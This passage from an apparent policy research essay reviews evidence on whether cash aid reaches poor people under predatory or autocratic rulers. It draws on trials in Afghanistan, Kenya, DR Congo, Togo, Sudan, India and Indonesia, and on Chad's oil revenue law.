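| Digital wallets in Venezuela | Unclear, probably at least a few percent | Nearly $18 million in total | Block the app, punish recipients |
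| Volunteer kitchens in Sudan | Roughly 10–25% where cash is scarce | Total unclear, but meals for about two million people | Detain volunteers, cut phone networks, besiege towns |
| Tankhaa in Afghanistan | 3–5% | $3–4 million a month | Stop the importer's goods or freeze its accounts |

None of these routes has carried enough money to support most of a population against its ruler's wishes. Giving a dollar a day to 20 million people would cost $7.3 billion a year before fees, more than five times the Somali remittances and over 150 times what Tankhaa carries.

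The Somali companies come closest, and their fees are low partly because they can work openly. North Korean brokers, who have to hide, charge several times as much. A larger programme is also harder to keep secret, because it needs more brokers, recipients and shops where people can spend the money. Eventually it also needs more imports, which a ruler can stop at the border without ever finding the brokers.

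## Does cash sent directly to people arrive?

Routes that evade a ruler carry little money, so a large cash programme would probably have to run openly. Several smaller programmes have run openly in poor or dangerous places, and most of their money seems to have reached the recipients. The best evidence from a country under a predatory elite comes from an experiment in Afghanistan.

### The Afghan experiment

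Callen and colleagues wanted to know whether very poor women could use digital money and whether the Taliban would take it from them. Elected community councils in Kabul, Herat and Mazar-i-Sharif chose 2,409 of the poorest households headed by women. Their average income over the previous month was about $4, and about 14 of their 21 weekly meals were only bread and tea, according to J-PAL's *Digital Delivery of Humanitarian Aid to Improve Food Security of Women*.

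Uplift Afghanistan, an American charity, sent 2,409 women about $45 each every two weeks for two months. The money went through HesabPay, an Afghan payment firm, and the women could spend it at registered shops but couldn't withdraw it as cash. In November and December 2022, 1,208 of the women, chosen at random, received their payments. The other 1,201 had to wait until January and served as the comparison group until then.

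In *Digital Humanitarian Payments to Vulnerable Afghans*, Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues report that they first hoped to do everything by phone, but women in two small pilots struggled to open accounts and spend the money. The team then held sessions where each woman opened an account with help and bought something from a nearby shop. After that, 99.75% of the women in the early group used their payments. The three who never did had all moved to other cities.

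While the payments lasted, women in the early group skipped meals on 0.76 fewer days a week, and their children were 12 percentage points less likely to have skipped any. The share of women who called themselves happy rose by 28 percentage points, from 15%, but that gain disappeared as soon as the payments stopped.

To check whether anyone taxed the payments after they arrived, interviewers asked the women whether officials or community leaders had requested money, food or other help from them or from anyone they knew. In the early group, 27 women (2.2%) answered yes to at least one question, compared with 21 (1.7%) in the group still waiting. Chance could easily explain the difference. A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the payments raised the share answering yes by at most about 1.6 percentage points.

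Before seeing any results, 91 academics and aid practitioners had predicted that the authorities would try to tax about 40% of recipients. They also expected only 43% of the women to manage to use the money.

### Would the women have admitted paying?

Women living under the Taliban have good reason not to complain about officials to a stranger on the phone. Callen and colleagues therefore also used a list experiment, which hides individual answers. One random group heard a few harmless statements and said only how many were true. A second group heard the same statements plus one about paying officials. If a tenth of the women had paid, the second group's average count should have been 0.1 higher. They found no such increase, but a woman who distrusted the caller could still have left the payment out of her count.

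Payment records provide a check that doesn't depend on honesty. The women spent 74% of the money at the shops where they had made their first purchase and 21% at other registered shops, while 3.5% went to accounts registered to individuals. Nobody could withdraw cash, so officials couldn't demand it from the women. But officials could have demanded flour instead, and the records would have shown an ordinary purchase.

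Taxing the shops would have been easier than taxing the recipients, because an official would have needed to visit 26 shops instead of 1,208 homes. The 26 shopkeepers hosted all the first purchases, so they took in nearly three-quarters of the money. The researchers reached 19 of them, and none reported an illegal tax or a demand for favours, though they had reasons to keep quiet. The shopkeepers did owe ordinary sales tax, which the study didn't count as diversion.

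It seems unlikely that all of these checks missed heavy taxation, so the result is probably right for these women in these months.

### Why other reports from Afghanistan are so much worse

SIGAR's interviewees described the Taliban taking aid through licences, hiring, contracts and lists of recipients. The experiment gave officials few such opportunities. It had no food convoys or fuel contracts. The community councils told local Taliban officials about the project but gave them no say in who received money. By contrast, Taliban men collected money from the widows' programme that SIGAR heard about, and asking genuine widows about taxes would not have revealed that theft.

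Some of the Afghan women thought officials left them alone because they were too poor to be worth taxing. But poverty doesn't protect people in Somali camps, where the camp's owner knows who gets aid and can evict a family that refuses to pay. The Afghan women were spread across 16 city neighbourhoods and received their money by phone. They typically spent more than 70% of a payment on the day it arrived, so a collector had little time to take it.

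The programme was also tiny. It paid out about $434,000 in all, or 0.004% of the $10.72 billion that donors provided after the Taliban takeover, so officials lost very little by leaving it alone. They could have stopped it, because the researchers needed Taliban approval and HesabPay needed a licence from the Taliban-controlled central bank. The experiment therefore shows that a predatory elite may let a small cash programme through, but not what it would do if the programme became one of the country's largest sources of income.

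Two months may also be too short for collectors to organise. Callen and colleagues found no increase in requests during the second month, but a permanent payment would give officials far longer to find out who received it.

The delivery cost of 6.7 cents per dollar also depends on the programme's size and length. It cost $12 to deliver $180 to each woman, and almost $10 of that went on finding and training her. If the payments had continued for a year at the same running cost, the figure would have fallen to about 2 cents. But the early report's similar estimate left out the partners' fixed costs, which a permanent programme would have to cover. Most programmes cost much more per dollar delivered. In *Can digital cash transfers serve those in active conflict zones?*, Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues cite a review of several countries in which the median programme passed on only 59% of its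 total cost to households as cash.

### What happened when the payments grew

UN agencies have since used HesabPay on a larger scale. WFP began working with the firm in 2023 and reports that 26,000 people opened accounts, benefiting 182,000 people in total. According to The Defiant's *HesabPay delivers UNHCR aid to 625,000 Afghan returnees on Algorand*, the UN refugee agency has sent $35 million through the firm's cards, mostly to more than 625,000 Afghans returning from abroad. That is about 80 times what the experiment paid out.

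The Taliban evidently tolerate more than a small trial. But these totals count money sent and don't show how much of it people kept. WFP's recipients can also withdraw cash, which is easier to take from them than credit at a shop.

In January 2026, Afghanistan's central bank met payment firms to discuss a decree by the Taliban's leader on collecting revenue through digital systems, according to *DAB Holds Meeting on Expanding Electronic Payments, Digital Revenue Collection* (Da Afghanistan Bank, 2026). The decree may concern only ordinary taxes and fees, but a government that collects revenue through the same firms that carry aid could easily add a charge on the aid. HesabPay was still operating that August, when it launched a Visa card for international payments, according to *HesabPay unveils Visa card for international online payments* (Qalandari, 2026).

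### What cash does in Kenya

GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends money to poor people by phone, provided the cash for two well-known experiments in rural Kenya. The experiments show what people can gain when money arrives, but neither tested whether a predatory elite would let it through.

Haushofer and Shapiro (2016), in *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor*, randomly chose households to receive either $404 or $1,525, adjusted for local prices. Nine months after the payments began, recipients consumed $193 worth of goods a month, compared with $158 for similar households that received nothing. Recipients also reported better psychological well-being.

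*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a much larger flow of money. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households in an area of 653 villages. At its peak, the programme added over 15% to the local economy. Recipients spent much of the money nearby, so their neighbours and local businesses also gained. The researchers estimated that each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50 and that prices barely rose.

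This is encouraging for anyone hoping to send poor places sums large relative to their economies. It also gives Olson's stationary bandit some reason to let cash through, since he can tax the extra trade. But Kenyan shops could restock when customers had more to spend, while shops in a besieged town such as El Fasher could not.

### How GiveDirectly's own staff stole from recipients

GiveDirectly's worst known fraud took place in South Kivu, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most recipients there had no SIM card, which links a phone to a mobile money account. Normally an independent agent would register a new card for each recipient, so that no GiveDirectly employee controlled the account. But reaching an agent in this remote and violent region could mean a long and dangerous journey, so GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards.

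In the Democratic Republic of Congo, some thieves registered SIM cards in the names of people due to receive cash, kept those cards, and put different ones in the recipients' phones, according to GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023). When payments began in August 2022, the money went to the cards the thieves had kept.

GiveDirectly's auditors and call centre should have noticed the theft, but the thieves had recruited people in every part of the local office and suppressed complaints from families who had received nothing. The scheme lasted until January 2023, when newly hired auditors found signs of fraud in another province, where payments had not yet started. The phone company's records then confirmed the theft in South Kivu.

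GiveDirectly first estimated the loss at about $900,000 and later raised this to just under $1.2 million for all its Congolese operations in 2022, which it described as 0.8% of the money it delivered worldwide that year. The share lost locally was much higher. The first $900,000 came from a programme with a two-year budget of $7 million, according to Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*. The thieves took 13% of that budget in about six months.

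About 1,900 of the programme's 5,191 families lost their first five months of payments. Some had gone into debt because they expected the money, as a mother of six explained in The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*.

GiveDirectly recovered only $11,500. It replaced much of its Congolese staff, sent recipients back to independent agents to register their cards, and separated the call centre more strictly from the field teams. It also added automated checks and an outside hotline for whistleblowers. In February 2024 it restarted payments in one village, then expanded to others after its auditors checked each one. It also began repaying the families.

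Because GiveDirectly paid people digitally, there was no convoy for gunmen to rob, but it still had to trust whoever linked each name to an account. The payments also left a record of where the money went, and GiveDirectly could not have identified the thieves without it.

### How much GiveDirectly loses

The fraud stands out in GiveDirectly's published losses. The 2020 and 2021 figures come from its 2021 fraud update, the 2023 and 2024 figures from its *2024 Risk Report* (2025), and the latest from its *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026).

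| Year | Known losses as a share of money delivered |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.18% |
| 2021 | 0.23% |
| 2022 | At least 0.8%, from the Congo fraud alone |
| 2023 | 0.31% |
| 2024 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 0.27% |

In 2025 GiveDirectly delivered $146 million to 439,000 people in ten countries and knew of losses of about $394,000, or 0.27% of the amount delivered. Its definition of losses is broader than most because it includes theft and bribery after recipients have been paid. Reported losses rose from 2024, partly because GiveDirectly changed how it calculates them.

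These rates are far below the 7.5% that Andersen and colleagues inferred from offshore bank data, but GiveDirectly counts only the cases it discovers. Its staff followed up with 17.3% of recipients in 2025, and some victims may have been afraid to speak. During the Congo fraud, the official loss in South Kivu in November 2022 would have been close to zero, because some of the people who did the counting were helping the thieves.

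GiveDirectly says it knows of no case in a decade in which an armed group diverted its transfers. That is reassuring, although much of its work has been in fairly stable countries such as Kenya and Malawi. Its losses also vary widely between programmes. In 2025 it lost 2.98% in a Congolese programme for people fleeing violence, eleven times its overall rate. GiveDirectly found and paid the people in that programme without meeting them.

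### Choosing recipients from phone records in Togo

Togo, which the Gnassingbé family has ruled since 1967, tried a method that gives local officials less influence over who receives cash. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had no reliable register of who was poor. It paid emergency cash by mobile phone through a programme called Novissi.

GiveDirectly and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped the government expand the programme. They used satellite data to find the poorest areas and phone records to find the poorest people there. Researchers surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, then trained a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from patterns of phone use, so that it could be applied to people nobody had interviewed. By December 2020 the project had paid 30,000 people, according to The Star's *Charity uses mobile phone data to identify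 aid recipients in Togo* (2020).

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) tested the method in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*. They measured exclusion errors, meaning poor people the programme should have selected but missed. The phone method made 4–21% fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government had considered. For example, if a geographic method missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss between 40 and 48. The phone method would have made 9–35% more exclusion errors than a complete register of households, which Togo did not have.

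A similar test in Afghanistan combined phone records with survey answers. The method's accuracy score in *Poverty Mapping* (2026) means that, given one very poor household and one better-off household, it would rank them correctly about 78% of the time. Such programmes can entirely miss households without phones, which may be the poorest of all, according to the same review.

Using a model to choose recipients can stop a village chief from adding his relatives, but the government still has influence. Togo's government ran Novissi and helped decide who could qualify, and it wanted the programme to reach people. A ruler who didn't want that could use the same system to exclude a region that opposed the government, and people there might not be able to tell whether the model or an official had rejected them. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether anyone took money from recipients later.

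### Finding people as they flee

GiveDirectly later used phone records in eastern Congo, where fighting had displaced hundreds of thousands of people. Veres, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting mobile money cash transfers for emergency relief using Call Detail Records*, describe the process:

1. After an attack, the phone company counts how many subscribers have moved away from each group of phone masts.
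2. Analysts at Flowminder, a non-profit, look for unusually large movements. They exclude places where masts have failed, because an outage can look like people leaving.
3. The company selects the subscribers who have most likely fled and gives their numbers to GiveDirectly.
4. GiveDirectly contacts them by text message, verifies their identities and sends the money.

After the first attack, 490 people received $125 each within a week, while aid there typically takes 100 to 130 days. Outside evaluators found that 91% of recipients reported recent displacement, according to GiveDirectly's March 2026 summary. Families who received their money sooner were less likely to take children out of school. However, the evaluators didn't assign fast and slow payments at random. Many of the slow payments went to people without a SIM card in their own name, who may already have been worse off.

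Working remotely kept staff out of danger and spared recipients from gathering where gunmen could find them. It also made fraud easier, and the programme lost 2.98% as a result. GiveDirectly now waits 30 minutes before sending each payment, to prevent fraud by mobile money agents, and checks identities more carefully. It says early results show less theft and bribery.

The method also needs a phone company willing to share its records. A government or armed group with power over the company could demand the same list of people who have just fled an attack and use it to find and harm them.

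Money on a phone is also less useful when banknotes are scarce. Mercy Corps (2025) reported a severe cash shortage in areas held by M23, a rebel group that had captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu. Banks there stayed closed for long periods and payment firms faced rising costs, so M23's control could reduce the value of digital aid even if the group stole none of it.

### A trial during Sudan's war

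In January and February 2025, researchers sent money to households in Sudanese cities while the army and the Rapid Support Forces were still fighting. Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2025), in *Can Digital Cash Transfers Serve Those in Active Conflict?*, randomly assigned 2,586 households to receive $50, $75 or nothing. They sent the money in a single payment, through a banking app, a digital wallet or phone credit that local shops would exchange for cash.

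Nearly all the chosen households confirmed receiving the money. About a quarter got it through a friend's or relative's account and paid a fee. Hunger rose in every group, but less among recipients. In the comparison group, 83% of households reported some difficulty getting enough food. The $75 payment lowered that share by 7 to 8 percentage points, while the effect of the $50 payment was too small to distinguish from chance.

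The benefits appeared larger in areas the RSF controlled, where people were worse off. But only about 5% of the households lived in those areas, so this is weak evidence about delivering money under the RSF. The sample also left out many of the people hardest to reach. The researchers did everything by phone, and more than half the households already had a bank account. After the payments, they asked whether the money had arrived, what fees people had paid and who had decided how to spend it. A family could have answered those questions truthfully without mentioning a soldier who later demanded a share.

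Neither the Afghan nor the Sudanese trial paid a comparison group in banknotes, so neither can show that digital delivery prevented theft. The World Bank and WFP plan to compare the two methods in a trial in South Sudan from April 2026 to December 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Impact Evaluation of Delivering Support as Cash versus Mobile Money*.

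## Which delivery designs have reduced theft?

India and Indonesia have run very large tests comparing old and new ways of delivering benefits. Their governments introduced a new method in some places and kept the old one in others, usually choosing the places by lottery, and economists measured how much went missing under each method.

### Checking who collects the money

India's rural employment scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Local officials record who worked, which gives them several ways to steal. If a labourer has earned 100 rupees, an official can report 150, pay her 90 and keep 60. He can also claim wages for a "ghost", a worker who doesn't exist, or for a "quasi-ghost", a real villager who did no work and doesn't know he has used her name.

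In 2006 the state of Andhra Pradesh started a project to pay these wages, and some pensions, through smartcards. Workers put their cards into a machine that checked their fingerprints, and a local woman employed through a bank gave them the cash. In 2010 the state restarted the project in eight districts where it had made little progress. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts there, with about 19 million people, received the new system (*Building State Capacity*, 2016).

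Households in the areas that got smartcards first earned 24% more from the scheme, although the government spent no more on it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage fell from 30.7% to 18%, but this is weaker evidence than the rise in earnings. The leakage rates are rough because the calculation has to correct for households that held several job cards, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the smartcards did nothing.

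Most of the improvement came from a drop in quasi-ghosts, real villagers in whose names officials collected wages. Once villagers held cards, officials could no longer collect those wages without them. Officials seem to have responded by giving villagers real work, since the share of households with work rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%. Workers were also paid 6 to 10 days sooner, and 90% of those asked preferred the new system. The estimated fall in wage theft was worth over nine times the system's cost.

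The cards did not measurably change the share of sampled households that did not exist or had moved away permanently, which was about 11%. After two years, only about half of payments used cards, and the state continued to pay people without them. Paying people without cards left an obvious loophole, but it also protected genuine workers who had never managed to enrol or whose fingerprints the machine couldn't read.

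### When the check stops the wrong people

The state of Jharkhand was stricter. It put fingerprint machines in the shops that sell subsidised grain and required recipients to link their ration accounts to Aadhaar, India's biometric ID number, according to Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. It later used the machines' records to decide how much grain each shop should get. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

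A 2020 draft of the study examined the two steps separately. In a randomised trial covering 132 subdistricts, fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage. A shopkeeper could still scan a customer's finger and hand over less grain than he recorded. People who hadn't previously linked an identity number lost 10% of their benefits on average.

Leakage fell only when the state began reducing each shop's next delivery by the amount of grain that should have been left over from the last one. Many shopkeepers no longer had that grain, so they had less to give their customers. Shopkeepers who had stolen grain in earlier months kept their profit, and recipients bore part of the loss from the deductions.

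Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards. In March 2017 its chief secretary announced that the state would cancel every card not linked to Aadhaar, according to The Wire. The state's food minister later confirmed that officials had cancelled the unlinked card of a family whose daughter had died.

A leakage rate alone does not show the trade-off. Suppose a list has 1,000 names, of which 100 are ghosts. A strict check removes 90 of the ghosts but also rejects 5% of the 900 genuine people, or 45 of them. Leakage falls from 10% to 1.2%, but one genuine person loses the entire benefit for every two ghosts removed. The check might still be worthwhile if the government used the savings to help more poor people, but Jharkhand's experience suggests that a government should first give people another way to prove who they are.

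### Asking for names before sending money

Bihar, one of India's poorest states, tried to stop theft earlier in the delivery chain. Its village councils received advances to run the employment scheme. When a council ran out of money, it certified that it had spent the advance and asked for more, and officials at two higher levels had to approve the request. Councils recorded the workers' names much later. After six months, the average council had entered details for only about 60% of its spending. An auditor who then looked for a worker might find that she had moved away or forgotten how many days she had worked.

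From September 2012, councils in 69 randomly chosen blocks (subdistricts) out of 195 got no advances for wages. Instead, a council official had to enter each worker's name and pay in a database, which then released the money automatically (economists call this just-in-time funding). Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2022) found in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* that these councils spent 24% less over the next seven months than councils under the old system.

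A survey of 9,670 households found no fall in the number of people who got work, so lower participation probably doesn't explain the fall in spending. Participation may even have risen slightly. The researchers also compared millions of names in the scheme's records with a census and estimated that the number of ghosts fell by 5%. The median wealth that officials declared was about 14% lower in the blocks that had changed systems, which also suggests less theft.

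The survey's estimates are imprecise because only about 3% of the surveyed households had worked for the scheme during those months. One of the researchers had also helped design the reform as head of Bihar's rural development department, which is another reason for caution. Still, the bank records, the census and the wealth declarations are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The workers gained little from this, and India's central government kept the savings. In the first months of the trial, people under the old system waited about 70 days for their pay, and the reform added another 46. Council officials often had to travel to a block office to enter the data, and the bank let small payment requests pile up before processing them.

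Local officials lobbied against the reform, few villagers had a reason to defend it, and Bihar dropped it in April 2013. The central government later introduced a similar system in most of India, partly because of the trial's results. Spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed down for several years, which suggests that officials did not quickly find a way around it. However, nobody surveyed workers to find out how much of the fall came from less theft and how much from lost work.

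Just-in-time funding makes it riskier for officials to invent workers, but they can still add extra days to a real worker's record. In Bihar, it also did nothing to stop clerks from demanding a cut when workers collected their wages.

### Telling people what they are owed

Indonesia's subsidised rice programme was meant to let 17.5 million poor households buy 15 kg of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. Olken had found at least 18% of the rice missing. Much of the subsidy was still being lost in 2012, when eligible households received only about a third of it, according to *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018). Village officials gave some of the rice to ineligible households, some disappeared, and eligible buyers paid 42% more than the official price. Only 30% of eligible households knew they were on the list.

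In 378 of 572 villages, again chosen at random, the government mailed eligible households cards showing that they qualified and how much rice they could buy. The subsidy they received rose by 26%. Ineligible households received no less than before, so the extra rice must have come from rice that had been going missing. The researchers estimate that this loss fell by 33% to 58%, depending on the method, with a wide margin of error around both figures.

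Printing the official price on the cards nearly doubled the gain, and so did posting the list of recipients around the village and announcing the programme over the mosque's loudspeaker. When everyone knows who is on the list, a household that gets too little can complain together with its neighbours. Protests did increase in villages with cards. Many cards never arrived, but the extra subsidy was still worth more than seven times what the cards cost.

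The Indonesian trial gives stronger evidence than the Ugandan newspaper campaign that informing people reduces theft, because the government chose the villages by lottery and did not change several other things at once. But a card only stops officials from hiding what people are owed. It can't stop theft before the rice reaches the village, and it depends on people being willing to confront the official who hands out the rice.

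### Replacing the official with a shop

In 2018 Indonesia began replacing its rice aid with electronic vouchers, which households could spend on rice and eggs at private shops. The government randomised the timing across 105 districts. The households it meant to help received 46% more assistance in districts with vouchers, according to *Electronic Food Vouchers*, the study's 2023 published version.

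Yet an earlier draft, *Food vs. Food Stamps* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), found no change in overall leakage. This is probably because village officials had been spreading the rice among many households, including ones that weren't on the list. Vouchers went to named accounts, so officials could no longer divide them. The intended households gained, mostly at the expense of neighbours who had been getting a small share. Some of those neighbours may also have been poor.

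Vouchers also cost much less to administer and gave people better rice, though prices rose modestly in remote villages. *Financial Spillover Effects from Electronic Government Transfers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) confirms that people could collect their benefits from the new banking agents, but finds no wider effect on their use of financial services. A shopkeeper with few competitors can still overcharge, and the government still decides who gets a voucher.

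### Sending auditors

Audits leave the delivery chain unchanged but raise the risk of getting caught. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken tested them on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers estimated what each finished road should have cost, and he counted any reported spending above that estimate as missing.

In J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, villages normally had a 4% chance of a government audit, but the government told about half of them that an audit was certain. The share of spending that went missing fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, even though many people considered the auditors' agency corrupt. The audits were worth their cost, but more than two-thirds of the theft continued.

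Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, according to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*. Workers know whether they were paid, but few can tell how much gravel is under a road. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because that kept the forms away from local officials.

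The two kinds of monitoring may also weaken each other. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation reduced theft only where there was no audit. Where there was one, villagers may have reasonably decided to leave the monitoring to the auditors. A payer who adds one check to another can't assume that the benefits will add up.

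### Where the thieves go next

When a reform closes one way of stealing, thieves may move to another, which economists call displacement. Muralidharan and colleagues looked for it in Andhra Pradesh. Officials could have claimed for more ghosts to make up for their losses, but total claims did not rise, probably because the state capped the budget. They could have moved spending to subdistricts without cards, but spending was almost identical in subdistricts with and without them. Pension officials could have charged more to put people on the list, but new pensioners reported no increase in bribes. The study could not measure theft from other programmes, though the officials who ran the worksites didn't manage any other programmes, which limited their opportunities.

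District officials in Bihar who lost their power to approve payments in some blocks might have demanded more from the others. To check, Banerjee and colleagues compared those other blocks with 85 neighbouring blocks outside the experimental districts. They found no sign that spending had risen in the other blocks to compensate.

Removing corrupt supervisors can increase theft. An official who has to give his superiors half of what he steals keeps only 50 of every 100 rupees. Once they have no hold over him, he keeps all 100, which doubles his incentive to steal. Village council heads in Bihar estimated that officials' cuts came to 21–30% of spending, so this was a real danger, but better audits seem to have outweighed it.

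Road audits in Indonesia shifted some corruption from theft to nepotism. When officials knew that auditors would check the accounts, they hired more of their own relatives to build the roads. Hiring a relative who does the work costs the village less than missing gravel, but the official still benefits.

Tighter controls can also change when officials steal. Banerjee and colleagues note that an official who expects such controls may take more before they arrive, for the same reason that Olson's ruler seizes the cow when he expects to lose power.

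Overall, these trials found less displacement than one might fear, but most of the thieves were minor officials who controlled one part of one programme. A predatory elite that loses its ghost beneficiaries can change the exchange rate or send police to collect from recipients, so the small amount of displacement in India is weak evidence of how such an elite would respond.

### These governments wanted less theft

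The main objection to relying on any of these results is that higher levels of government supported the efforts to reduce theft. India's central government was paying for the employment scheme, so it had a reason to catch village officials who stole from it. Senior officials in Andhra Pradesh gave the smartcards years of attention. Indonesia's central government mailed the cards and sent the auditors. Both countries counted as electoral democracies when the employment and rice trials began, though V-Dem now classes India as an autocracy.

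These designs mostly work by giving the top of a government more information about people lower down, or more control over them. This helps when the thieves are at the bottom, but it can make theft easier when they are at the top. A ruler who controls the payment database could add thousands of ghost recipients himself, and he would no longer need to share the proceeds with district officials. His police could also use a fingerprint register to see who receives money, which has political uses beyond theft.

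Some of the designs depend more directly on democracy. Indonesian villagers could protest about missing rice because most village heads faced competitive elections and few villagers would have expected prison for complaining. Olken's audits worked best where the official would soon face an election. Under the Taliban, a man who monitored food deliveries told SIGAR that his team's reports of theft had led to beatings.

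Two of the Indian reforms had powerful supporters, but Bihar still abandoned just-in-time funding after seven months, and Andhra Pradesh almost scrapped its smartcards in 2013 because local officials kept passing on complaints about them and rarely mentioned the benefits. The trial's results helped to save the smartcards. A ruler who profited from the old system would have welcomed the complaints as an excuse to scrap the cards.

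Even if the objection holds, an autocrat may welcome a design that stops his subordinates from stealing, as long as he decides who benefits. A district official who steals a widow's pension takes money that the ruler could have used to reward somebody more important or to prevent a protest. Olson's stationary bandit keeps other thieves away for similar reasons.

### What China and Ethiopia add

China, an autocracy, has a minimum income scheme called *dibao* that tops up poor households' incomes to a level set locally. Chen, Ravallion and Wang (2006), in *Di Bao*, studied it in the country's largest cities and concluded that its payments were better targeted at the poor than those of any other programme they knew of in the developing world. Little of the money went to better-off people, but most of the urban poor received nothing.

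The scheme did worse in the countryside, where incomes are harder to check and village officials have more discretion. *Unconditional Cash Transfers in China* (Golan, Sicular and Umapathi, 2017) found that it missed many poor households and paid many that weren't poor. Officials often favoured relatives and friends.

Beijing later campaigned against this, and the number of rural recipients fell from about 54 million in 2013 to about 35 million in 2018. Like Bihar's spending, these figures are ambiguous. Some of those 19 million people may have had no right to the money, some had probably become less poor, and others may have lost help they still needed. China's national totals aren't enough to settle the question. In Bihar, researchers also had a comparison group and a household survey to help answer it.

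Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme began in 2005 and soon supported over seven million people, mostly by giving them food or cash for work on local projects. Foreign donors paid most of the cost, but the government ran the programme and local committees helped choose the recipients. That makes it a closer parallel to foreign AI wealth than a scheme that China funds itself is.

Ethiopia's safety net programme reached many poor people, but Gilligan, Hoddinott and Taffesse (2009) found in *The Impact of Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme and its Linkages* that early payments fell far below the planned level and had little effect on the average recipient. Recipients who got at least half of the planned amount became more food secure by some measures. The shortfall doesn't prove theft, since late funding and weak administration would look the same in a household survey.

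Political connections have also affected who gets aid in Ethiopia. Caeyers and Dercon (2012), in *Political Connections and Social Networks in Targeted Transfer Programs*, examined food aid after the 2002 drought, before the safety net began. Households with close associates in official positions were about 12% more likely to receive free food. This favouritism was on a much smaller scale than the organised theft of emergency food that donors found in 2023. The amount of theft can evidently vary a great deal between programmes and periods under one government system.

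These cases show that an autocracy can run a large payment scheme that reaches many poor people. Togo's Novissi showed something similar on a smaller scale. But China and Ethiopia have strong administrations by the standards of poor or recently poor countries, and their rulers had reasons to want these schemes to work. The studies also measured who received help and didn't compare losses between delivery designs. The Afghan experiment took place under a predatory elite but didn't compare designs either. It is therefore still unknown whether any of the Indian or Indonesian reforms would reduce theft by a ruler who was himself the main thief.

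### Whose cooperation each design needs

An outside payer could copy parts of these designs by refusing to send advances, demanding names before each payment, and hiring its own auditors. It would play the role that the central government played in Bihar, but without the power to dismiss or prosecute anyone. It would also need the ruler's permission to work in the country.

| Design | Route it closes | Main route left open | Whose cooperation it needs |
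|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint cards with exceptions | Collecting a cardholder's wages without her | Ghosts without cards, false work records | Ruler, banks, recipients |
| Strict identity checks tied to deliveries | Claiming grain for customers who never came | Shopkeepers who hand over less than they record | Ruler, shopkeepers, recipients with working IDs |
| Just-in-time funding | Spending advances without naming workers | Extra days for real workers, cuts at payout | Ruler, village officials who enter the names, banks |
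| Cards stating what people are owed | Hiding the price and amount from recipients | Theft before delivery to the village | Ruler, recipients who can safely complain |
| Electronic vouchers | Village officials dividing up the aid | Overcharging by shops, a false list of recipients | Ruler, banks, shops |
| Certain audits | Billing for materials nobody used | Jobs for relatives, bribes to auditors | Ruler, auditors, local officials who hand over accounts |

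## Did past oil windfalls reach ordinary people?

An outside payer has more power over a ruler if it controls the money before it reaches him. Outsiders have tried to control oil money this way several times. Oil is the closest precedent for AI wealth because a few workers can produce an enormous income.

### Chad: a spending law that lasted seven years

In the late 1990s, a group of companies led by Exxon planned an oil pipeline of more than 1,000 km from southern Chad to Cameroon's coast. They wanted the World Bank involved because they feared Chad's government might seize the project or break its contracts. The Bank financed only a small part of the cost, but it insisted that Chad first pass a law on how to spend the income.

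Chad adopted the law in January 1999, and the Bank approved its loans in June 2000. The companies would pay royalties and dividends into an account at Citibank in London. After debt payments, the law divided each $100 as follows:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Health, education, rural development and other priorities | $72.00 |
| General government budget | $13.50 |
| Fund for future generations | $10.00 |
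| Oil-producing region | $4.50 |

In Chad, a committee that included members from outside the government had to approve the spending. It could refuse a request but couldn't prosecute anyone. The law also didn't cover taxes on the oil companies' profits, which became a large part of the country's oil income when prices rose.

Chad's oil began to flow in 2003. In December 2005, as rebels threatened President Idriss Déby, parliament rewrote the law on how oil revenue was spent. It abolished the fund for future generations, made security a spending priority and raised the general budget's share from $13.50 to $30 of every $100. The World Bank suspended its loans in January 2006, which also froze the London account that held the oil revenue. Rebels attacked the capital in April, and Déby threatened to halt oil production unless he got the money.

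The Bank lifted the suspension that month. On July 14 it signed an agreement in which Chad promised to spend 70% of all revenues on reducing poverty, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. NGOs objected that the agreement did not undo the damage from the rewritten law.

In September 2008 the World Bank collected what Chad still owed on its loans and withdrew, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Chad's resource curse*. The Bank's evaluators later rated the programme unsatisfactory and found that it had not achieved its aim of reducing poverty and improving governance.

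The World Bank had most of its power over Chad before the pipeline was built. By 2008 Chad's government was earning well over $1 billion a year from oil and needed only about $66 million to repay the Bank. When oil revenue later fell, from 24.8% of GDP in 2011 to 4.1% in 2017 according to the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, Chad had already abolished its savings fund.

### Iraq: food for everyone and kickbacks for Saddam Hussein

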